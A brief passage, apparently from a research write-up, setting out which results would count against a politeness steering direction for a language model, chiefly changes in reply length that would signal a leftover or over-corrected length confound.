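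The clearest evidence against the direction would be a change in reply length whose whole interval lies outside the tolerance. Longer replies would mean that part of the confound remains, and shorter replies would mean that the adjustment removed too much. A rise in politeness on open questions but not in one-sentence answers would also count against the direction, because the gain would seem to depend on the extra length.
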